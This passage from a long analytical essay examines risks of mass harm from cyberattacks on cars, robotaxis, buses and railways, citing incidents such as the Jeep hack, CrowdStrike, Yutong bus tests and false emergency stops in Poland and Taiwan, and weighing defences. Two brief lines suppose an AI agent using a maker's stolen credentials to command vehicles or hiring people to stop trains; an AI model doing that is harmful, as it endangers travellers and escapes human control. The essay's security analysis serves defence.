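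The 80% crash rate matters almost as much. It requires an attacker to disable cars' brakes at any speed. Consumer Watchdog cites the 2015 Jeep experiment as evidence that this is possible, but Miller and Valasek could disable the Jeep's brakes only at low speed. Many cars move slowly at rush hour, but crashes at that speed are less likely to kill anyone.

The figure of one death per 200 is an average for ordinary accidents, but the estimate applies it to each hacked car, so it counts a collision between two hacked cars twice. Correcting this would lower the estimated toll, while accounting for the loss of airbags would raise it.

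Even with these doubts, the lower figure is hard to dismiss. With the other assumptions unchanged, the crash rate would have to fall from 80% to below 6% for the toll to drop under 50. The first step is probably the weakest, because nobody has shown that an attacker could infect 2.4 million cars with software able to override their brakes and keep it hidden for weeks.

The same attack would be much too small to cause the gridlock in the Manhattan study. Consumer Watchdog estimates that around 19 million vehicles are on US roads at the busiest time, so 168,000 infected cars would be less than 1% of the traffic. An attack could therefore kill hundreds of people without closing a city. Stopping enough cars to close a city might kill few people directly.

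In a statement quoted in Security Magazine's *Report Warns of Possible Mass Casualties from Automotive Cyberattacks* (2019), NHTSA said that it was reviewing the report and that it relied on "data, science and facts". The quoted statement did not address the death toll.

Consumer Watchdog's immediate remedy is a 50-cent switch that lets drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. The switch would do little against the attack the group describes if the malicious software were already in the car and set to start at a particular time. The group acknowledges that the switch would mainly help get cars safely back on the road afterwards. Its longer-term remedy is to remove every electronic connection between a car's internet-connected parts and its driving controls. That would protect the brakes better, but carmakers could no longer repair safety-critical software remotely. Consumer Watchdog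 estimates that it would take about 18 years for half the vehicles on the road to have this design.

### When cruise control gets the wrong information

Hacked cars might also keep moving but respond wrongly to traffic. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) simulates six kinds of attack on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. Broadly, the attacks make a car act on late, misdirected or false information about its own motion or the cars ahead.

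The simulation puts ten cars on a single-lane ring road 300 metres long, with 25 metres between them, so every car has another in front of it. Some cars have adaptive cruise control and the rest have simulated human drivers. All follow the Intelligent Driver Model, as in the Manhattan study, with different settings for human drivers, electric cars and combustion cars. Each run lasts two minutes, and the attack takes place between the 60th and 90th seconds.

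Li and colleagues compared four arrangements of affected cars: one car, two separated cars, three separated cars, and three cars of which two were next to each other. Three of the six kinds of attack caused no collision in any arrangement. Two caused collisions only when affected cars were next to each other. One caused collisions in every arrangement, although Li and colleagues give detailed results only for a single affected car and argue that the other arrangements would also end in collisions.

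Combining attacks did not always do more harm. One attack combined two others and caused no collisions, although one of those two had caused collisions by itself. Electric cars generally kept steadier speeds and gaps than combustion cars, but in the single-car case they collided about 3 seconds after the attack began, compared with about 29 seconds for combustion cars. Li and colleagues link the earlier collisions to electric cars driving faster and following more closely.

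If an attack hacks a random 5% of cars, both cars in any given pair of neighbours will be hacked 0.25% of the time. At 20%, the figure is 4%. Four times as many hacked cars would therefore produce sixteen times as many hacked pairs, so the danger from these two kinds of attack could grow much faster than the number of cars involved. This supports Vivek's suggestion of keeping neighbouring cars from being hacked at the same time.

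The results are less useful for estimating casualties. The simulation records whether cars touch, but not how hard they hit or whether anyone gets hurt. Average speeds were moderate, at roughly 40 to 57 kilometres per hour. The simulation leaves out drivers who notice the danger and take over, separate emergency braking, and a second lane to swerve into. Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead with the car's own sensors, whereas most of these attacks interfere with messages between cars.

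### Robotaxis that stopped together

Robotaxis provide the closest real test of many cars stopping at once, because the same software drives every car in a fleet. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve round them.

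Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. So many requests arrived together that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warned about robotaxis losing contact with the people who assist them remotely.

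The confirmation system had worked in smaller power cuts, but it failed in this one because too many cars needed it at once. A fallback that is reliable for one car may therefore not be reliable for a fleet. In the five-step chain, this means that replication can itself cause the fallbacks to fail. An estimate based on the failure rate in everyday driving would not account for this.

Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. In the Manhattan model, disabled cars stay in their lanes. A car that can still reach the kerb obstructs traffic much less, so the number of stopped cars needed to cause gridlock depends on whether they can pull over.

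Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, was more worried about a larger emergency. "What if this had been an earthquake?" he asked in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and predicted that thousands of robotaxis would block the road. Even without a hacker, ambulances would then face blocked streets when the most people needed them.

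A second fleet began stopping on the roads of Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. The cars were robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. According to AP, police blamed a "system malfunction" for stopping more than 100 cars but did not explain what had gone wrong. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops.

Some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger opened the door and got out.

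Police reported no injuries, but there were some minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. About a hundred cars stopped, far fewer than the 2,500 that left most of Manhattan connected in the model. Collisions can therefore begin long before gridlock, because each car that stops in fast traffic creates a risk of a crash.

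The lack of injuries is only mildly reassuring. If 100 stops injure nobody, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about 3 injuries per 100 stops. At that rate, 20,000 similar stops would injure 600 people. The real figure may be far lower, but one evening in Wuhan is not enough evidence to show that. It is also weak evidence about Consumer Watchdog's scenario, in which cars cannot brake at all, because the robotaxis appear to have braked under control.

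After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced a software update to help its entire fleet cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Ordinary cars receive software updates too, and Consumer Watchdog lists several that went wrong. In February 2018, a Chrysler update disabled the touchscreens and rear-view cameras in some of its cars. That September, Tesla owners reported that an update had stopped Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, from working.

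Neither fault affected the brakes, but a software update can. In May 2018 the magazine Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3, partly because its braking was inconsistent. About a week later Tesla sent new software to every Model 3, and when the magazine retested the same car, it stopped nearly 20 feet (6 metres) sooner. An error in that update could have lengthened the stopping distance of every Model 3.

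## Manufacturers' remote access to cars and buses

In 2018, Tesla could change how the brakes worked on every Model 3 from its own servers. Many makers of cars and electric buses, and some makers of household robots, now have similar remote access to their products. This access is more useful for harming many people at once than a flaw in a single vehicle.

Miller and Valasek had to search a mobile network for vulnerable Jeeps, and a command that worked on one model might have failed on another. Anyone who controlled a manufacturer's update server would avoid both problems, because the server already has a connection to each vehicle and a record of which software fits which model. The vehicles are also built to accept the software it sends.

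A car typically downloads an update over a mobile network, checks the maker's signature and installs the software while parked. A faulty update will pass this check if the maker has signed it.

A software update can also give more control than the remote commands Sam Curry's group could send to Kias and Subarus. It can change how a car responds to its pedals, if the maker can update the controllers involved.

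### Who could send a harmful update

A manufacturer might misuse its own remote access. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* describes the case of Newag, a Polish company whose trains stopped working after visits to a competitor's workshops. Hackers who examined the trains blamed the software, but Newag denies this. A vehicle maker has little reason to kill its customers, but it might disable vehicles for commercial reasons, as Newag is alleged to have done.

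A government might instead order a manufacturer to misuse its remote access, and the company's good intentions would be little protection. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security raises this concern about China and Russia in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). According to the bureau, Chinese law can compel companies to support national security work and often forbids them to disclose the request. Chinese rules also require companies, including makers of vehicle systems, to report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them, which could give the state a stock of unfixed flaws to exploit.

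An outsider might break into the maker's systems or steal its credentials. In December 2020 SolarWinds, a US software company, announced that Russian intelligence had broken into its systems. The hackers hid malicious code in one of the company's software updates, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says this affected more than 18,000 users, including over 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The operation was for spying, but the bureau argues that Russia could use vehicle software in the same way. Vehicles would also accept commands from an AI agent with the maker's credentials as if they came from the maker.

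Finally, the maker might make a mistake. An error differs from the other causes in its timing because it takes effect whenever the maker happens to release the software, and the first failures warn everyone else. Someone acting deliberately could keep harmful code inactive until it had reached the whole fleet, then start it everywhere at rush hour.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In the best-known example of an honest error, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software on 19 July 2024. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start properly often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

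During the outage, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some US emergency call centres had trouble taking calls. The outage did not cause mass injury, even though its reach and replication far exceeded anything demonstrated on cars, because most of the machines had very little control authority. They ran check-in desks, tills and office software, so their crashes did not set any physical equipment in motion.

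Airlines and hospitals also had time to use their fallbacks. An airline that loses its check-in system can ground its aircraft, and a hospital can return to paper records for a day. Some patients may still have suffered from delays, but such cases are hard to count, as are those involving ambulances stuck in gridlock.

A similar error in a car could be harmless or deadly, depending on when it took effect. A bad update that stops a parked car from starting makes its owner late for work. One that installs normally and then shuts down the power steering an hour into a journey may cause a crash. Parking the car during installation protects against only the first kind of failure.

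### The test of a Chinese bus in Norway

Ruter, which runs about half of Norway's public transport, wanted to know what a foreign maker could do to its buses. In August 2025, according to Newsday, it took two electric buses into a mountain near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese company that sells more buses than any other maker. The other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

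According to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025), Ruter ruled out surveillance through the buses' cameras because they were not connected to the internet. The remaining question was whether anyone could interfere with the buses through their online connections.

The Yutong bus could receive updates remotely, but the VDL bus could not. Thubron reports in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter found Yutong could reach the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but reported no evidence that Yutong had ever tried.

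Ruter did not find that Yutong could drive the bus remotely. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that, according to the Norwegians, nobody could steer it remotely to cause a crash. A social media post that Thubron reproduces claimed that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses by overheating their batteries. The conclusion he quotes from Ruter is only that the bus could be stopped or prevented from running. Starting a battery fire would require much more control than switching off the power, and the post does not demonstrate that Yutong could do it.

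The bus was also fairly easy to protect. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that it had only one access point to critical functions, so an operator could block outside access to them. The testers also found flaws in the Chinese platform that delivers the updates. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* says that they reported the flaws, which have since been fixed. An outsider might have used those flaws, so Yutong's intentions were not the only concern.

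Yutong denied that it could control the buses. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that these cover comfort, displays and diagnostics, not vehicle control. The apparent contradiction with Ruter may arise because Yutong was explaining how it uses its access, while Ruter was asking what the access would allow. Yutong's promise to seek approval protects passengers only if the bus rejects unapproved updates.

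Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz. If all of them lost power at once but could still brake, the immediate result would be traffic jams and stranded passengers, with some risk of collisions. The danger would be greater if people needed the buses to escape a separate disaster. MTV Uutiset reports that the Helsinki region plans to use its buses to evacuate residents in an emergency. About half of its buses are electric, and about half of those are Yutongs, so an attacker who stopped the Yutongs could remove about a quarter of the fleet during an evacuation.

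After the Norwegian findings, the Danish transport company Movia opened an investigation into its own buses. Its chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, said that any electric bus or car with online software, not just a Chinese one, could in principle be deactivated remotely. Britain's Department for Transport and National Cyber Security Centre also began a review of the country's roughly 700 Yutong buses. Money.bg, drawing on British newspapers, reports that experts considered a remote shutdown "technically possible", but that a source close to the investigation said there was not enough evidence that one had ever happened.

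Some Finnish operators have already disconnected their Yutong buses from the network, so they can no longer diagnose faults remotely. Johanna Wallin of the Helsinki transport authority warned that disconnection could also affect warranty repairs. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that removing a SIM card does not solve the security problem. Viseth (2026) reports in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* that Ruter now wants to buy more European buses, but that it also suggested anyone worried about naivety should look at private cars.

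### The American ban on Chinese and Russian technology

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in the systems that connect private cars to the outside world or let them drive themselves. The bureau feared that China or Russia could use these systems to collect data on Americans or manipulate their cars. It described a scenario in which several vehicles fail at once, blocking major roads and causing collisions, and warned that an altered self-driving system could open a door while the car was moving.

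The rule took effect on 17 March 2025, but its bans start later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) gives the dates:

| What the rule bans | Start |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity or self-driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Selling new connected cars if the maker is under Chinese or Russian ownership or control, even if it builds them in the US | Model year 2027 |
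| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware, or cars containing it | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

The ban on makers applies even if every part of the car comes from elsewhere. The bureau's reason is that a maker has direct access to all the systems in its vehicles and faces little outside oversight before selling them.

The rule has large gaps. It excludes software written before 17 March 2026, unless a company linked to a foreign adversary alters it after that date. It also excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot do all the driving, although the Jeep experiment depended on such features to reach the steering and brakes. Officials considered covering six vehicle systems, including battery management, then narrowed the list to two after companies objected to the scope. The ban on connectivity technology still makes the excluded systems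 harder to reach.

Vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) are exempt too, so the rule would not stop an American city from buying the bus that Ruter tested. The bureau said it left out commercial vehicles because their supply chain was too complex. But it called the security risks from such vehicles grave and promised a separate rule for trucks and buses.

In 2026 Congress took up a broader bill on connected vehicles, the Connected Vehicle Security Act. It would add Iran and North Korea to the list of countries and extend the restrictions to certain battery electronics, airbags and seatbelts, according to Mondaq's *Congress Introduces Legislation To Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July, according to Dautermann (2026) in *Foley Automotive Update*. The bill would also ban sales by companies more than 15%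 Chinese-owned, which could include Mercedes-Benz.

### Trade or safety

Critics say such bans protect domestic carmakers more than drivers, and American officials have given that claim some support. When the Commerce Department announced its rule, Lael Brainard, then the president's economic adviser, began her statement by warning that "China is trying to dominate the future of the auto industry". Buying from a friendly country would not have prevented the Jeep or SolarWinds break-ins, since Jeep is an American brand and SolarWinds was an American company.

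Polestar, the first company to lose its place in the US market, is barred from selling new cars there from model year 2027, according to Brown's *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026). The Chinese group Geely owns both Polestar and Volvo, but Volvo has not faced a similar ban, which raises questions about consistency. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) infers that the government cares about how a brand develops and manages its software, not who owns it. But the rule does cover ownership, so Volvo more likely has one of the individual exemptions that the rule allows.

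One company told the bureau during its consultation that the threat was hypothetical, since Chinese and Russian firms have good reason to avoid starting a conflict. The bureau agreed that the rule is meant for possible future attacks, but replied that a government might still decide that the strategic benefit of an attack outweighed the drawbacks. That is most plausible during a war, when a government would worry less about ruining a carmaker's export business.

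Other companies asked the bureau to accept compliance with ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard, in place of a ban. The bureau refused to treat the standard as sufficient on its own. The best argument for considering a maker's origin is that security standards mainly keep intruders out, and a government that can give orders to the maker doesn't need to break in.

Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* describes a Senate plan to ban such cars from military sites starting in July 2027. This plan is harder to explain as trade protection, because keeping cars off bases does little for American manufacturers. At least some of the security concern must therefore be genuine, although it appears to be mainly about spying.

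A ban based on origin can therefore reduce the danger that a hostile government will order a maker to act, but it does little about stolen credentials and nothing about mistakes by permitted makers. Of the possible causes, only mistakes are publicly known to have stopped millions of machines within hours. By allowing exemptions, the bureau acknowledges that other protections can work. It says a combination of security standards, outside audits, stricter reporting and controls on company governance might make a risky supplier acceptable.

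### Safer ways to send updates

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small share of the fleet, watches for problems, then gradually sends it to the rest. Suppose a faulty update would cause a crash in one of every 1,000 cars on its first day. Sending it to a million cars at once would cause about 1,000 crashes, while sending it to 10,000 cars first would cause about 10, and the maker could then stop the release.

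Staged release is more likely to miss a rarer fault. If the update causes a crash in only one of every 100,000 cars, there is about a 10% chance that the fault will show up in the first 10,000 cars. But it would then cause only about 10 crashes across the whole fleet, compared with 1,000 for the more common fault. Staged release is therefore best at catching the errors that would do the most damage. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for the type of file that caused its outage.

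Releasing updates in stages works much less well against sabotage. Software that stays inactive until a chosen date, as in Consumer Watchdog's scenario, will look normal at every stage. Staging also delays urgent repairs. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a maker that updates 1% of its cars first leaves the other 99% exposed while it waits.

Requiring several signatures on an update makes sabotage harder. A car might accept an update only if it is signed with three of five keys, held by different people in different places, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Uptane, an update system for cars that Justin Cappos helped design, also requires information from two separate sources to agree before a car installs anything, and manufacturers can keep some of the keys offline.

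If all five key holders work for the same company, a government that can give the company orders can obtain all five signatures. Giving one required key to the bus operator or an independent inspector would prevent this. Ruter could move toward this because the Yutong bus's design lets it isolate the vehicle and monitor updates before they take effect. However, a transport company may struggle to find a few malicious lines in a large update, and an outside signature adds little protection if its holder approves every update.

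A vehicle can also refuse dangerous commands while it is moving. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports a more limited form of remote control in General Motors' OnStar service, which the company says can stop a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed but leaves the driver in control of the brakes and steering. Someone who misused the slowdown command against an innocent driver could still cause a collision on a busy road, but the driver would have a chance to pull over.

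Such a refusal protects people only if an update cannot remove it. If the rule is part of the ordinary software, whoever controls the updates can delete it and then send the command. The rule therefore belongs in a separate controller that a technician can change only by connecting to the vehicle in person. The controller should also measure speed itself, in case an attacker falsifies the vehicle's speed reading.

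The drawback is that the maker can no longer fix flaws in that controller remotely. Owners would have to visit a workshop, and the slow progress of the Jeep recall suggests that many would put it off.

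## Radio attacks on trains and trams

Railways used equipment that blocks dangerous commands long before they had computers. A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at high speed its stopping distance is much longer than its driver can see, so careful driving alone cannot prevent collisions. This equipment makes it easy to stop a train and hard to cause a crash, but it gives less protection once people have to start the trains again by hand, as a collision in Spain showed in October 2026.

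### How railways keep trains apart

Engineers divide a railway line into sections and normally allow only one train into each at a time. Signals beside the track must keep other trains out of an occupied section. La Voz de Galicia's *El sistema de señalización falló minutos antes del choque mortal de trenes* (2026) compares these signals to traffic lights.

Many lines use a weak electric current in the rails to detect trains. The current holds a switch closed. When a train arrives, its wheels short-circuit the current, the switch opens and the signal turns red. A fault such as a broken wire also interrupts the current and turns the signal red.

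Junctions have points, the movable rails that send a train one way or another, so they also need interlocking, which is logic that prevents conflicting routes. Once a signaller has set a route across a junction, the interlocking keeps signals at stop for any train whose path would cross that route, and it locks the points until the train using the route has passed.

Automatic train protection guards against driver mistakes. LZB, the older Spanish high-speed system, continuously checks a train's speed and position and can apply the brakes. Newer European lines may have no trackside signals, because the driver receives permission to proceed by radio. If the radio network fails, trains on those lines must stop, according to KPMG's *The economic impact of a systemic cyber incident to the rail network* (2025), a study for the British government.

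To cause a collision, an attacker has to defeat several of these protections at once, but triggering any one of them can stop a train. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three independent protections, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of falsely triggering each one and a 10% chance of defeating it. The chance of triggering at least one, which is enough to stop the train, is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of defeating all three, which a crash would require, is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

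The gap is smaller if the protections share a weakness, and even fail-safe equipment can have design errors. In 2011, faulty signalling near Wenzhou, China, showed an occupied section of track as clear, and one high-speed train ran into another, killing 40 people. *China mulls space-based control system for high-speed rail. Can it be hacked?* (Chen, 2026) describes a Chinese study which found that controlling trains by satellite might prevent a similar disaster but could also let hackers crash trains deliberately.

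In a 2017 opinion article for HSToday, the terrorism specialist Dave Sloggett argued that an attack on signalling could make trains collide or derail, but that terrorists would need inside knowledge because each control system communicated in its own way. He worried that common standards would remove this obstacle. His concern is real, since Spain is now replacing LZB with a standard European system, but more people also look for flaws to fix in a widely used standard.

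### False emergency stops in Poland and Taiwan

Polish railway staff can broadcast an emergency radio signal that halts trains nearby. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast it without permission near the north-western city of Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped, and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. *Polish rail signalling malfunction could be linked to Russian sabotage* reports that the railway also paused freight traffic as a precaution. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023) reports that the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin played over the radio after the trains stopped, and that passengers were in no danger.

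More false signals followed, and nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that another 25 passenger trains stopped in four regions on 29 August, and that a spokesman for the network operator again said passengers had been in no danger. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) describes the arrest of two men in Białystok, on the opposite side of the country from Szczecin. One was a serving Polish police officer, although the anthem had suggested a Russian link.

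The people who sent these signals could only trigger the emergency stop. They could not release a train's brakes or send it onto another line. Once stopped, the trains were in their least dangerous state, so they needed no further fallback.

Radio Poland reported concern that anyone with a simple walkie-talkie could disrupt the rail network by sending false alarms. Checking the sender's identity would block most false alarms, but people could die if the check rejected a real one. A railway therefore has good reason to tolerate some false stops, as long as stopping is safe.

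A similar incident happened in Taiwan on a more modern radio system. At 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, the high-speed railway's control centre received an alarm that appeared to come from one of the company's handheld radios. The centre's computer passed the alarm to nearby trains, and the drivers of three passenger trains and one empty train braked by hand (聯合新聞網, *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*). Staff inspected the line, and normal service resumed 20 minutes later (Shan, 2026, *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*). The four trains were delayed by a total of 48 minutes, and none of the reports mentions an injury.

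Prosecutors indicted a 23-year-old university student on 7 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). They are seeking a two-year prison sentence and say he acted out of curiosity about radio technology. His lawyer reportedly called the transmission an accident. Thubron writes in *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains* that the transport ministry has ordered a review of railway radio security and that the system had reportedly been in use for 19 years.

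### The brake link on American freight trains

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* explains that a long American freight train carries a device on its last car that sends information to another device in the locomotive. Many of these devices also let the driver apply the brakes from the rear. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, and releasing the air applies them. If the train breaks in two, the pipe breaks as well and both halves stop.

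In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that the radio link between the devices at the head and end of a train did not properly check who was sending commands. According to its *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could send false commands to stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

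The brakes are designed to stop a train suddenly, but if cars in different parts of a long train slow down at different rates, they can push against each other and derail. Brake failure would be much worse, since it defeats the fail-safe design. CISA mentions that false commands might overwhelm the brakes but does not estimate how likely this is, and no public demonstration has shown whether it can happen. The possible harm also depends on the cargo. In 2013, in an accident that involved no attacker, a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, after its locomotive brakes lost air pressure.

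CISA describes the flaw as "not exploitable remotely", meaning that the attacker has to be near the train and cannot act over the internet. Every version of the link has the flaw, so many trains are vulnerable, but stopping many of them at once would require transmitters in many places. To stop trains this way, an AI agent running on a distant server would have to hire people or take over radio equipment near the track.

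The industry has chosen to replace the link rather than repair it. Siemens' *SSB-065467* says the flaw is in the shared protocol and no software fix is currently planned, so the company cannot offer a specific remedy for its own devices. A manufacturer that changed only its own devices would risk making them incompatible with those of other manufacturers.

According to CISA, the Association of American Railroads, whose standards committee maintains the protocol, is working on new equipment and looking for ways to reduce the risk in the meantime. Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw* reports that the association declined to patch the old system and plans to introduce its replacement by 2027. It also reports that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, first told the government about the flaw in 2012, 15 years before that target date. Trains that still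 carry the old devices after the replacement is introduced will remain vulnerable.

### The trams of Łódź

In January 2008, police in Łódź, Poland, questioned a 14-year-old boy about a series of tram accidents. Staff had suspected outside interference when a driver tried to turn right and his tram veered left. Its rear wagon derailed and hit a passing tram, and another derailment injured 12 passengers, according to iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system*.

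The boy had built a device resembling a television remote control, which used infrared light, not radio. He admitted moving the points three times and derailing one tram, according to a police statement in Dark Reading's *Boy operates public trams 'like a giant train set,' causing four derailments*. Press reports gave a higher number of derailments, with four in that article's headline. A news agency report posted on a railway forum by marknewton (2008) also reports 12 people slightly injured.

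Forum members wondered how anyone could have moved points underneath a vehicle, which a fail-safe system should prevent. The user marknewton relayed a friend's explanation that Łódź drivers set their own routes with onboard infrared controls. If so, the boy's device imitated a driver's ordinary command. The points apparently had no effective lock to stop them moving under a tram.

Trams run at moderate speeds and their drivers watch the road ahead, so the interlocking that protects main lines may seem less necessary. In Łódź the driver was the main fallback, but he could do little once the wheels had taken the wrong track. Low speed probably kept the injuries minor.

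The boy's attack covered a smaller area than the one that stopped trains across Poland in 2023, but it injured passengers because he controlled the points rather than the brakes. Applying a train's brakes is nearly always safe, whereas points are safe in either position but dangerous if they move at the wrong moment. Cutting power to the points after a tram had derailed would not have reversed the derailment.

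### Starting again after a stop

The collision in Spain began with a fault, and no investigator has reported an attack. At 8:31 a.m. on 28 October 2026, the LZB train protection system failed on part of the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville. The failure affected six trains over about 63 kilometres, according to Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026). Trains stopped, and controllers then let traffic resume under a backup system that relies on trackside signals.

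A train belonging to Iryo, a private operator, was still stopped near Urda because its driver could not get it moving. Behind it, a train run by the state operator, Renfe, received permission to proceed at 8:36 and was moving by 8:43. Eight minutes later it was travelling at about 236 kilometres per hour, and at 8:53 it hit the Iryo train at an estimated 160 to 200 kilometres per hour. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) reports 69 dead and 200 injured among the 538 people on the two trains.

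Investigators describe a chain of faults, instructions and actions, and have not settled on a cause. Renfe says its train followed the instructions it received, according to Sur in English's *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (2026). Early reports in La Voz de Galicia suggested that the control centre had authorised the train to continue despite a red signal. The driver of another Iryo train, about 50 kilometres away, also received a mistaken order to resume normal running, but spotted the error and insisted on going more slowly.

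Spanish investigators had already warned about mistaken restart orders. In June 2024 a train left Cuenca station against a stop signal, and its automatic protection system applied the brakes. A controller who had not understood what had happened then told the driver to continue. A colleague caught the mistake, and no other train was ahead. La Voz de Galicia's *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (2026) reports that investigators found 15 similar overruns between January 2023 and March 2025. They asked for technical safeguards because the only effective barrier left was a person checking that the track was clear. Adif, the infrastructure manager, rejected three of their recommendations and had not finished reviewing its restart procedures by the end of 2025.

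An attacker might cause a crash without defeating the interlocking. Stopping many trains forces staff to work by hand, under pressure and with weaker protection, and one of them may make a fatal mistake. This would be an unreliable way to cause a crash. According to laSexta's *El tren Iryo de Urda pasó una revisión en profundidad*, Óscar Puente, the transport minister at the time, said that the same kind of protection failure had happened 170 times in 2026. Nearly all of those failures must have ended without a disaster. But an estimate of harm that treats every stopped train as safe will leave out the rare crashes that do happen.

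Driving slowly after a restart would remove much of the danger. In November 2026 the investigators recommended that, after such a failure, drivers should temporarily go no faster than 40 kilometres per hour and always be able to stop within the distance they can see, according to La Región's *La investigación de Urda pide limitar la velocidad de los trenes* (2026). A train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 40 kilometres per hour it has between one-sixteenth and one-twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at the estimated speed of the Urda impact. However, the limit would lengthen the delay after every failure, so an attack meant to disrupt service would do so for longer.

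### A week without train radio

The KPMG study considers a much larger stoppage, in which a cyberattack shuts down the train radio system across Great Britain for a week. Drivers and signallers lose their usual means of talking to each other, as well as the emergency call that stops all trains in an area. A few lines that depend on radio signalling close at once. Trains on the other lines can run at up to 100 miles per hour (161 km/h) for four hours, then at up to 60 miles per hour (97 km/h).

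KPMG and the government officials who helped design the scenario meant it as a reasonable worst case, not a prediction. KPMG had no comparable attack to measure, so it used figures from Storm Eunice, which struck Britain in February 2022. It assumed 53% of scheduled trains would not run and passenger journeys would fall by about a third.

| Source of the cost | Estimate (£ million, 2024 prices) |
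|---|---|
| Direct cost to Network Rail, which runs the tracks | 123.5 |
| Longer journeys for passengers | 281.3 |
| Lost working days | 116.7 |
| Lost output from disrupted freight | 520.1 |
| Wider effects on supply chains | 760.1 |
| Total | 1,801.7 |

Freight disruption and supply chains account for 71% of the total. KPMG assumed that industries such as construction would cut production in proportion to the materials they failed to receive, but acknowledged that firms could probably find substitutes for some of them. The true cost might therefore be well below £1.8 billion.

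In an actual outage on 23 June 2026, Germany lost its train radio. All trains in the country stopped from 10:30 p.m., and engineers fixed the problem in about 90 minutes, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026). No evidence of a cyberattack has emerged. Under the British rule in KPMG's scenario, most trains could have continued at up to 100 miles per hour throughout. That rule strands fewer passengers, but trains run without the emergency call, which would matter if a second problem, such as an obstruction on the line, arose before the radio returned.

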